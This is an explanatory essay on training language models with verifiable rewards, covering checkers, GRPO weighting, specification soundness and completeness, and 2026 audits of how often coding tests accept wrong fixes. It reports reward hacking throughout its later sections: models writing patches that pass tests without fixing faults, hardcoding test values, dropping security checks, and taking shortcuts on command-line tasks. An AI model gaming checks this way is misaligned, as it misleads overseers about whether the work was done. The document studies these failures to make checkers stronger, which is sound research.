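# Writing Tests, Checkers and Environments for AI Training: Whether Specifying Correctness Replaces Judging Answers

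## How training with verifiable rewards changes what people contribute

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine the probability of each possible next token, and the program picks one partly by chance. Developers first fit the weights to a very large body of text, then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

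People set the standard for scoring a model's answers, either before or after the model has answered. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they make judgments about particular answers by comparing ones the model has already produced, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they write a specification, which is a statement of what counts as correct, completed before anyone has seen an answer. It might be a set of software tests, and a computer applies it to every answer the model gives.

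### The training loop

RLVR trains a model on tasks, each of which combines a prompt that sets an objective with a checker, a procedure that scores attempts at it. The model makes its attempts inside an environment, which consists of the files, tools and simulated programs it can use and the rules for how they respond. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe the same parts but call the checker a "grader" and note that the industry has not settled on its terms.

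Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The task's author supplies two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 must give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 must give 2.5. The model makes eight attempts at the same prompt, which differ because it chooses tokens with some randomness. Two are right. Five sort the list and return a single middle element, which is wrong for lists of even length. One forgets to sort. The checker runs both tests on each attempt and gives 1 for passing both and 0 otherwise, so two attempts score 1 and six score 0.

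The next step weights each attempt by comparing it with its group. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the weight is the attempt's score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct functions and lowers the probability of those in the other six. A cap on how much one step can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, keep the changes small. The model receives only a pass or a fail for each attempt, with no explanation of what was wrong, so whatever it learns about lists of even length comes from the contrast between the passing and failing attempts.

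*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with pass/fail scores, the weight on each passing attempt is the square root of the ratio of fails to passes. For a group of eight attempts, this gives the following values.

| Attempts that pass | Weight on each pass | Weight on each fail | Sum of the positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
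| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The first and last rows show why a model learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Each score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the computing time spent on the attempts is wasted. This matters most for hard tasks. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) used a set of hard mathematics problems, of which a small model solved only about 35% after ordinary GRPO training, even with 16 tries at each. He argues that the signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed, partly because a group of eight then contains the most pairs of one right and one wrong answer (16 pairs, against 7 when a single attempt passes). He bases this argument on his training runs and does not claim to have proved it.

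Task authors therefore have to adjust difficulty as the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If the model never passes a task, the task may be either hard or impossible.

The training loop produces too many attempts for a person to read each one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At this stage, people supplied questions, reference answers and tests, but no worked solutions for the model to imitate.

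### Why RLHF replaced written goals with verdicts

RLHF began as a way to train systems without writing down their goals. Reinforcement learning had done best where a clear score already existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that many goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". One of their examples was a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its writer wanted. They wanted a method that would work when people can recognise the behaviour they want, even if they can neither define nor demonstrate it.

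The researchers had a program act in a simulated world, such as a video game or a physics simulator. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and said which was better, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a second neural network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each clip a score R, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so a clip that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The program then learned to earn high scores from the reward model, which could score far more behaviour than the contractors could watch. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

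The best evidence for training on human choices is a comparison in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. They called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The comparison covers a single trick, and the method's inventors reported it themselves. They also reported a weakness of the method. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

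Developers later applied RLHF to language models, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. RLVR keeps most of that method. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which gave RLVR its name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The function returns a fixed reward (10 in *Tülu 3*) if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The data set had roughly 30,000 prompts, each with a way to check the answer. Adding a reward model's score to the verified reward gave noisier results. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen that, over long training, the model being trained learns to exploit them.

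Both methods use a machine to score attempts, but the scoring standard comes from different places. An RLHF reward model learns its standard from many human judgments, and nobody has to state what those judgments have in common. Under RLVR, someone has to write the standard, in code or in words, for each task or family of tasks. This is the work of writing goal functions, which the 2017 researchers hoped to make unnecessary.

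### The main kinds of checker

The simplest checker is an answer key. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, Lambert and colleagues compared the last number in the model's answer with the stored one. This method ignores the reasoning behind the number and requires the right answer to have one recognisable form. When a problem has several solutions, a program can instead check whether an answer follows the rules. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand. One generates Sudoku puzzles and accepts any grid that obeys the constraints, even if it differs from a solution prepared earlier.

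Unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check that it does what it should, serve the same purpose for software. DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each came with a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests, and an attempt counted as correct if it passed all the tests. Much of this material is a by-product of ordinary software maintenance. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline that takes a repair a programmer has already made, separates the fix from the accompanying tests, and keeps the tests as a checker only if the old code fails them and the repaired code passes. The programmers who specified correctness in these cases were maintaining their own software and had no AI model in mind.

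Office work usually leaves its result in an application, so the checker inspects the application's state. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model must build a pivot table showing revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the checker compares the outcome with a reference solution. Whoever writes the checker has to decide, before any attempt exists, which differences matter, such as whether a correct table in an unexpected part of the sheet should pass.

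A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. A person may need to contribute only one formal statement, for instance that for every whole number there is a larger prime, and the checker accepts any valid proof of it. DeepSeek left proofs out of its data because their correctness is hard to determine. Formal proofs avoid that difficulty, but the person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

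Much work has no answer key, test or theorem. For this work, developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that another model applies to each answer. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical scheme, in which a smaller commercial model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges each criterion separately. Criteria are weighted 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by importance, and certain faults subtract from the total. With no such faults, an answer that meets one criterion of the highest weight and one of the lowest, but misses one in the middle, earns 1.3 out of 1.9, or 0.68. Companies that sell rubrics hire specialists to write them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* mentions management consultants and professional designers for a rubric on PowerPoint slides. Rubrics extend RLVR to open-ended work, but with what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a strong dependency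 on the quality of the verifier. They also blur the line between specifying correctness and judging answers, because the criteria are written in advance but a model still judges each answer.

### The claim that specification is the scarce skill

One can argue from these changes that the valuable human skill in training AI has moved from judging answers to specifying correctness. The argument has four premises.

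1. People now make most of their contribution in advance. Of the prompts DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, about 80,000 had checkable answers and 66,000 were general questions for reward models, and even the preferences behind the helpfulness reward model came from another AI system. The chip company NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a single RLVR stage that covers software, office work and mathematics and extends to chat and safety, where human preferences used to be the usual guide. How strictly "verifiable" applies to a chat reply is open to question, and neither example measures hours of human work.

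2. The model learns what the checker rewards, whatever the author meant. Take the second test out of the median task. Seven of the eight attempts now pass, five of them wrong, and every wrong one gets the same positive weight as the two correct functions.

3. Correct checkers, which accept right answers and reject wrong ones, are hard to write, and harder for larger tasks. The Qwen Team regard every checker as a proxy for what a person intends, and note that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes a gap. For long programming projects they call the construction of a faithful checker an open problem. Their evidence comes from coding, on their own models.

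4. The scarce human skill is therefore specification. Zeng and colleagues expect "environment engineering" to become as basic to building language models as the preparation of data.

The fourth premise follows from the other three only with further assumptions, and the two main objections are to those assumptions. The first is that specifying still requires judging, because an author can find out whether a checker is right only by looking at particular answers and deciding whether it scored them properly. The second is that models may come to write the checks themselves, in which case the skill of specifying a task need not be scarce among people even if the task is hard to specify.

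## What it means for a checker to be correct

A checker can reject an attempt that does what the task's author wanted (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't (a false positive). In the median task, dropping one test produced five false positives, and training reinforced those wrong functions. Training on false negatives makes correct behaviour less likely.

### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a software specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. By these definitions, a sound checker has no false negatives and a complete checker has no false positives.

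Sets make these definitions exact. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents what a user wants as a set of programs, because more than one program will usually do. For example, someone who wants to copy a code repository doesn't need the program to reinstall the copying tool, but wouldn't mind if it did. Let U be the set of attempts the checker's author would be content with, and C the set the checker accepts. The checker is sound if every member of U is in C, and complete if every member of C is in U. It is fully correct only if C and U are the same set.

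Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete. Improving one can also damage the other. If an attempt has to pass every test, each added test can only shrink C, so it may remove wrong attempts and, if the test is badly chosen, right ones too.

Other authors use "soundness" for the opposite property. In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it proves every true statement. By analogy, a checker is sound if everything it accepts is right, which is Lahiri's completeness. A "sound" checker can therefore be one that never fails good work or one that never passes bad work, and the reader has to find out which.

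### Two small tasks

One of Lahiri's examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, someone who wants one copy of each number expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while someone who wants to drop every number that occurs more than once expects 1, 3, 4. A test that requires 1, 3, 4 is correct for the second person, but for the first it rejects every function they want and accepts functions they don't. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 would not distinguish the two readings, since both leave that list unchanged.

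Lahiri specifies the second reading with two conditions that apply to any input. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. These conditions exclude 1, 2, 3, 4. They accept 4, 3, 1, though the changed order may or may not matter to the user. They also accept 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither condition limits how often a number appears in the result, so a function that adds duplicates could pass.

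The other example asks for the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for this task in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving programs correct. It had two clauses:

- if a value is in the result, it is in both input lists;
- no value appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it for any inputs, because an empty list has no elements to violate either clause. To fix this, the first clause should require that a value is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

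Lahiri exposed the fault by measuring completeness, which involves altering a test's known correct output and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. The example below uses the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, with four alterations chosen for illustration.

| Output | Right? | One-way clause | Two-way clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | no | rejects | rejects |
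| 2, 2, 3 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | no | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | no | accepts | rejects |

The one-way version rejects two of the four wrong outputs and scores 50%, while the two-way version scores 100%. The score depends on which mistakes the tester thinks of. If all four alterations had added a number that didn't belong, the one-way version would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. If the one-way version were used in training, a model could earn full reward by writing a function that always returns an empty list.

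### From passing the check to achieving the purpose

A program can inspect every part of a list. Most useful work has its purpose somewhere a program can't fully see, and a correct result at the computer may still fail to achieve it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, gave the standard account of this gap in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguish three kinds of statement:

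- a requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true of the world;
- domain knowledge, K, is what is true of the world whatever the software does;
- a specification, S, is what the software must do at the points where it meets the world.

*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes the condition that connects domain knowledge (K), a specification (S) and requirements (R) as K, S ⊢ R, which means that R can be proved from K and S together. Instead of K, *The meaning of requirements* (Michael Jackson, 1997) uses E, for environment, and some university courses use D.

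Jackson's example is a lift. The customer requires the lift to stop at the floor a passenger has asked for. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so it can't observe the car directly. The specification is to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch it off. This works because the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, close enough to step out. If worn brakes let it rise 10 inches, the same software would stop it 1.75 inches too high. The software would still meet its specification, but K would be false and R would not be met.

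The same relation applies in training. The checker corresponds to S, since it fixes what an attempt must do, and the training environment corresponds to K, since it determines what the model's actions bring about. The person writing the checker hopes that any attempt that passes it, in a world that behaves like the environment, does what they wanted. An error in either the checker or the environment can let an attempt pass without doing so.

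Suppose a model has to refund a customer in a simulated shop, and the checker looks for a refund entry in the shop's database. If the simulated shop pays every refund at once, but the real one holds large refunds for a manager's approval, the model will learn to tell customers their money is on its way when it isn't, even if the checker is faultless.

A crash landing in Warsaw in 1993 shows the same failure in a real system. In the simplified version in Daniel Jackson's lecture slides, *a new way to think about specifications* (2018), a function of the Airbus A320 had to be disabled exactly when the aircraft was in the air. The specification disabled it exactly when the wheels sent no pulses indicating that they were turning. This works as long as wheels always turn on the ground, but on a wet runway they can slide over the water without turning.

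When the argument from K and S to R fails, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, tell their students to look in three places. The software may do too little, the designers may have assumed too little about the environment, or the requirement itself may be wrong. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives an example of a wrong requirement. An automatic handbrake must release when the engine speeds up, because the designers take that as a sign that the driver wants to move off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so the brake can release on a parked car even if the software meets its specification and the sensors work. Testing against the written requirement would not reveal the fault.

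Zave and Jackson also require K and S to be consistent with each other. Jureta explains that without this condition an impossible specification would count as a solution to every problem, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The counterpart in training is a task that the environment makes impossible, such as saving a report to a folder the model has no permission to write to. No attempt can pass, so it is trivially true that every passing attempt satisfies the author's wishes.

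A requirement may also concern something the software can't detect. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't tell one passenger from another, so no software could do this without new equipment. Similarly, a checker that looks only at the final state of some files can't check any requirement about how the model did the work. The Qwen Team point out in *The Verification Horizon* that tests can confirm that a repair works but not that the model arrived at it legitimately.

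*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) says that once someone has found a suitable K and S, the remaining work is largely the technical matter of implementing S. Under RLVR, the model implements S, but the people who build tasks still have to find K and S, which is the work Zave and Jackson regarded as requirements engineering.

### Why tests need someone who knows the answer

A test specifies the correct output for one input. It bears on other inputs only through the tester's assumption that a program that gets this one right will get similar ones right. In the median task, the test on the list 4, 1, 3, 2 specifies the answer for only one of the 10,000 possible lists of four digits. A function that stores the expected answers to the task's two tests and returns 0 for every other list passes both.

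Testing works because ordinary mistakes affect many inputs. If a function is wrong on half of all lists, ten random tests will miss the fault about 0.1% of the time. If it is wrong on one list in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. How confident a tester should be after the tests pass depends on what kinds of mistakes the programmer is likely to make. Training a model to pass the tests favors the kinds that the tests miss.

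More tests help, but each one needs a correct output to compare against. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines whether the behaviour is correct. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether each output is right. This is the kind of judgment RLHF uses, except that the tester can make it before the model attempts the task.

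Testers have found ways to reduce the number of these judgments. One method that Barr and colleagues survey is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other when nobody knows what any single output should be. For example, shuffling a list shouldn't change its median, and reversing the sign of every number should reverse the sign of the median. A common faulty median function sorts the list and returns a single middle element, which might be the upper of the two when the length is even. Such a function passes the shuffling check on 4, 1, 3, 2, returning 3 each time. With the signs reversed, the sorted list is −4, −3, −2, −1 and the function returns −2, when it should return −3 to match its first answer. The check catches the fault without anyone having to work out that the median is 2.5.

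Somebody still had to know that a median behaves this way and pick the relation that exposes this mistake. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The Qwen Team cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 as a further reason to doubt that a perfect checker is possible. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes, such as "returns the median of every list", that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

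No checker can determine for every program whether it computes medians correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then returns the median of its own input list. Q computes medians correctly if P eventually stops, and never answers if P runs forever. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

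The theorem applies only to a checker that must always give a correct answer about arbitrary programs on unlimited inputs. A checker can still find out for certain whether a program gets 20 particular lists right within a time limit. Many answers aren't programs, and a number or a completed Sudoku grid can be checked completely against the rules of the problem.

A checker can also accept a program only if the model supplies a proof that it works. If built properly, such a checker never accepts a program that violates the formal statement, but it rejects correct programs that come without a proof. In Lahiri's terms it is complete but not sound, while a logician would call it sound but not complete.

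Practical verifiers also fall short of the ideal. Councilman and colleagues built one for Ansible, a language for configuring computers, partly because they expected such a specialised language to be easier to verify than a general one. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

Rice's theorem therefore supports the Qwen Team's claim only for programs that must be right on every possible input. Their main argument, that people don't fully state what they want, doesn't depend on the theorem. It applies equally to spreadsheets and reports, where the theorem is irrelevant. Even a perfect decision procedure would establish only whether a program meets the property someone wrote down. Under the one-way "common elements" specification, it would approve a program that always returns the empty list.

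### Who can say that a specification is right

Code can be tested against a specification, but there is no comparable standard for testing the specification itself. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Checking a specification against example outputs relies on someone's judgment that those outputs are right, and comparing it with a reference solution relies on that solution doing what the user wanted.

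Zave and Jackson's conditions also depend on informal checks. They require a proof that the domain knowledge K and the specification S together imply the requirements R. But the customer confirms only informally that R expresses everything they want, and K is checked informally against the facts.

Michael Jackson explains why the informal part can't be removed. A computer's instructions have precise meanings, but the words people use about the world do not. His example is the word "flight" in an airline's system, where it isn't obvious whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, or whether one flight can consist of two legs on different planes. If a task asks a model how many flights an airline operated in May, whoever writes the answer key has to settle both questions. More computation can't settle them, because the answers depend on what the person asking wants to know.

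A user has authority over what they want but can still be mistaken about whether a formula expresses it. In the "common elements" case, an automatic method found a flaw that experts had missed. Across the whole evaluation, it found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had passed over. The method still relied on human judgement, because it compared specifications with outputs that people already accepted as right. The experts misread a general rule, but any of them would presumably have rejected an empty list as the common elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4.

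This gives some support to the objection that specifying depends on judging. Lahiri's own TiCoder system relies on users' judgment, asking them to approve or reject sample outputs rather than read specifications. In one exchange, the user rejects a result that lists the shared number 2 twice. Another user might have approved it, and for that user even the repaired "common elements" specification would be wrong, because it forbids repeats.

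Often the person whose intent matters can't be asked, as with tasks built from old software repairs. The Qwen Team note that the real purpose of such a repair may come from unrecorded conversations, a project's habits, or its maintainers' expectations. They therefore built an automated judge to find tasks whose instructions and tests don't match, and measured its accuracy against labels from human annotators. Those annotators had to infer the maintainers' intentions from the same incomplete record.

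## Tests that accept wrong answers

A test suite accepts a wrong program if the program's mistake doesn't affect any of the inputs the tests use. The mistake can be an honest one. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, includes a task close to the "common elements" one: return the elements that two lists share, without repeats and in ascending order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong answer that ChatGPT gave. In simplified form it looks like this:

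```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function collects the shared elements and sorts them. The last line then converts the sorted list to a set, a Python collection without repeats, and back to a list. This conversion is unnecessary because no repeats remain, and it can undo the sorting because a set doesn't keep its elements in order.

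| Input lists | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and an empty list | empty list | empty list |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 and 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows come from HumanEval's own tests, and the function passes all of them. It fails the fourth, which Liu and colleagues added.

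The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8. Since 8 has remainder 0, it comes out before 1 and 6. The numbers 0 to 7 always come out in ascending order, so a thousand more tests using only those numbers would not reveal the fault.

Because these three tests never change, they would reward the wrong function every time in training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts this with random scoring errors, which tend to cancel out over many attempts.

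### From three tests to a hundred

Checking generated code with three tests was once normal. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks. For each task, crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote a problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to extend such suites automatically. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing tests, then proposes new inputs that are likely to be difficult. A simpler program makes many variants of these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus then runs both the reference solution and the model's code on every input and compares the outputs, so nobody has to work out the correct output for each new test.

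An extension of HumanEval raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. In the corresponding extension of MBPP, Zhang counts 105.4 extra tests per problem, against 3.1 in the original. When Liu and colleagues rescored 26 models on the larger HumanEval suite, the biggest fall in pass rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many tries a model had at each problem. The ranking also changed, and two openly available models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT scored higher than it did.

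Zhang's figures suggest how often three tests accept wrong answers. Before any training, he drew 16 answers per MBPP problem from a small model and ran both suites on them. Of the answers that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. The figure fell to 13.7% when he excluded failures he attributed to causes other than wrong code, such as faults in the extra tests. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

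### What an attacker can get past the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, with the tests that came with the programmers' own fixes. For each task, the model receives an issue (a user's description of a bug) and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines 49 of these tasks, drawn from the astropy and Django projects, to measure how many accept a wrong patch. Rajan published the audit in June 2026 and had revised it by November.

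1. An attacking model receives the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan asks it for up to three patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault.
2. He runs the patches that the attacker rates as likely to succeed in the task's own environment.
3. If a patch passes, he compares its text with the reference patch and discards exact matches, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.
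4. For the rest, a second model writes a script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and records whether the issue mentions each one. Rajan runs the script on the reference and on the attacker's patch.

He calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch on 11 of the 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs.

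| Attacking model | Shown part of the reference? | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and that anyone who reports one should name the attacker and repeat the runs. A low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak, so nobody can certify a suite permanently.

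Another of his results shows why. Over the three runs, Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of the 49 tasks at least once, and on 35 of those 39 it produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. Much of what protects a hard task from a weak model is that the model can't write any code that passes, right or wrong, and this protection shrinks as models improve.

The same effect makes public scores hard to use as evidence of weak tests. Across 134 systems with public results, the pass rate on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap disappears when the comparison includes only tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass. Rajan describes the remaining gap as real but modest.

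The 57.8% figure is an upper estimate for two reasons. A model in training doesn't see the reference patch, and without it the attacker's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also give different results from the reference without being wrong. In one task, the reported problem is that a version number ending in "dev", such as 1.14dev, causes an error. One passing patch fixes this by removing the "dev", while the reference patch also handles versions such as 1.14rc1. Whether the narrower patch is wrong depends on whether the request covers those versions too. A person read all the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 run, and counting only those the reader considered hacks gives 16.3% of tasks. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference. The sample is also small and covers only two of the 12 projects in the collection.

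### When the "exploit" is the right fix

The June version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, or 14 tasks. For the revision, Rajan compared the attacker's patches with the reference and found that on three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. Two of these patches differed from the reference only in using "return None" instead of "return", which means the same in Python.

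Rajan told the attacker not to fix the fault, but a correct patch also passes the tests. Many real repairs are only a line or two long, so an attacker looking for a short patch that passes may well find the correct one. This happened most when the attacker had not seen the reference fix and so couldn't avoid it. In those runs, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it had seen part of the reference. The attacker sometimes labelled its own patch as the true fix. Rajan adds that the model may have remembered the published repair from its training data.

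Running the tests can't distinguish a successful exploit from a correct fix, because both pass. Telling them apart requires another standard of correctness, which in the audit is the reference patch.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

An attack shows what the tests would allow, but a model honestly trying to fix a fault may seldom write the patches an attacker would. Rajan therefore also examined attempts that developers had already used for training. The SWE-smith project makes bug-fixing tasks by inserting faults into working code, so the reference fix undoes the inserted change. It released 5,016 attempts that it had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests had the same role, because the project kept an attempt only if its patch passed them.

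Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 code repositories, excluded attempts whose patch matched the reference, and ran the same kind of comparison on the rest. The comparison gave a usable result for 873 attempts.

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to a model that read the issue, both patches and the results for each of the 169.

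The reviewing model labeled 91 of the other differences harmless, such as changes in output order or format, and could not classify 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

A second model reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate lies between 6.4% (both reviewers agree) and 10.5% (either reviewer says so). A third reviewer mostly agreed with both on the 40 cases it checked. All three reviewers were models from the same family as the model that wrote the comparison scripts, and no person labelled any case. The agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they may make the same mistakes.

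The 60 wrong fixes include a patch that loads only 400 of the 589 components it should, and one that drops two security checks from a login service. Others check for the particular values used in the tests. Rajan repeated the audit on data from R2E-Gym, another public set of programming tasks, where the first reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 attempts to be wrong fixes. In a set released by NVIDIA, the figure was 2.3% of 384 under a stricter procedure, which he regards as a lower bound. Zhang found that such attempts had little effect on small models in short training runs.

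### Why audits of the same tests disagree

Two other audits from 2026 cover more ground, and each defines an error differently.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line, such as installing and configuring software. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts, without showing them the checker. Another model then read the 4,848 passing attempts and classed 75% as hacks that had not done the work. The rest were legitimate solutions, even though the models had been told to avoid them. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistaken verdicts.

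Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, instead collected 4,487 ordinary passing attempts by leading models on five sets of programming tasks. For each attempt, an auditing model lists the prompt's requirements, looks for any that the attempt may have broken, and writes a new test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second model then checks the test against the prompt alone and rejects it if it demands something the prompt doesn't ask for.

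The two conditions guard against different mistakes. A model that writes a test from the prompt may expect the wrong output, and running the reference exposes that. A test based only on the reference may fail an attempt that makes a different but acceptable choice, and the second model is meant to catch that. If a requirement is only implied and the prompt is ambiguous, Yao and colleagues blame the prompt rather than the attempt. Even so, they found that 1,545 of the passing attempts, or 34.4%, broke a requirement.

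| Audit | Material | Who made the attempts | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attack | 49 bug-fixing tasks | models told to pass without fixing the fault | a passing patch behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks |
| Rajan, training data | 873 passing attempts | a model trying to fix the fault | a different result on a case in the issue, which a model then judged to be a wrong fix | 6.9% of attempts |
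| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | models told to look for shortcuts | a pass without doing the task, in a model's judgment | 16% of tasks |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing attempts | models trying to do the task | failure on a new test of a requirement, which the reference passes | 34.4% of attempts |

The share of tasks that can be hacked isn't comparable with the share of passing attempts that are faulty, because a task counts as hackable if even one wrong patch passes, however rarely a model would write it. On SWE-bench Verified, Yao and colleagues found fault with only 7.6% of passing attempts, while Sonnet 5.5 could hack more than half of the tasks Rajan sampled.

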